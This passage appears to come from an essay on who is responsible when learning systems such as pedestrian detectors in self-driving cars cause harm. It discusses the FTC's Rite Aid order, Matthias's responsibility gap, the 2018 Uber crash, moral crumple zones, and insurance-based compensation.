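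Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so the order is now mainly useful as an example of the checks the FTC then considered reasonable. The FTC has since abandoned disparate impact, but the case relied on its separate power over unfair practices. That power covers substantial injuries that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Applying that power to cars would be harder, because a pedestrian is not a customer of the car company.

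### The responsibility gap

A more basic objection is that nobody may be responsible for what a learning system does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. The maker of a conventional machine decides how it works and tells the operator how to use it. A learning system develops its behaviour from examples or experience, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept harms that nobody is responsible for in the traditional sense.

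He is right that no engineer could have predicted that the detector would miss this particular girl. But the company could predict from the audit that the car would brake too late for about three times as many children as adults, and it could decide whether to release the car. Similarly, a drug company cannot tell which patient will have a bad reaction, but we still expect it to test the drug and decide whether it is safe enough to sell.

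The argument is stronger for a system that keeps learning after release, because earlier tests may no longer describe it. A company can avoid this problem by keeping the detector's behaviour constant between updates and repeating the audit before each one. If it lets the detector learn on the road without further checks, it has chosen to give up some control.

Often the bigger practical problem is that several people have some control and the blame falls on the wrong one. After the 2018 Uber crash, prosecutors did not charge the company, although it had chosen to delay emergency braking. The human operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a nearby person with little control over it.

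The law can avoid some of this by deciding in advance who pays, as Britain does by making the insurer pay. John Danaher points out in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that compensation may not satisfy people who want to see a wrongdoer punished. An insurer that pays the girl's family has done nothing wrong. A legal duty to test would partly address this problem, because a company that broke it would be at fault whatever its detector had learned. If the company tested properly and the car still failed in a way no reasonable test would have revealed, the family could receive compensation even though no one was to blame, as happens after many ordinary accidents.
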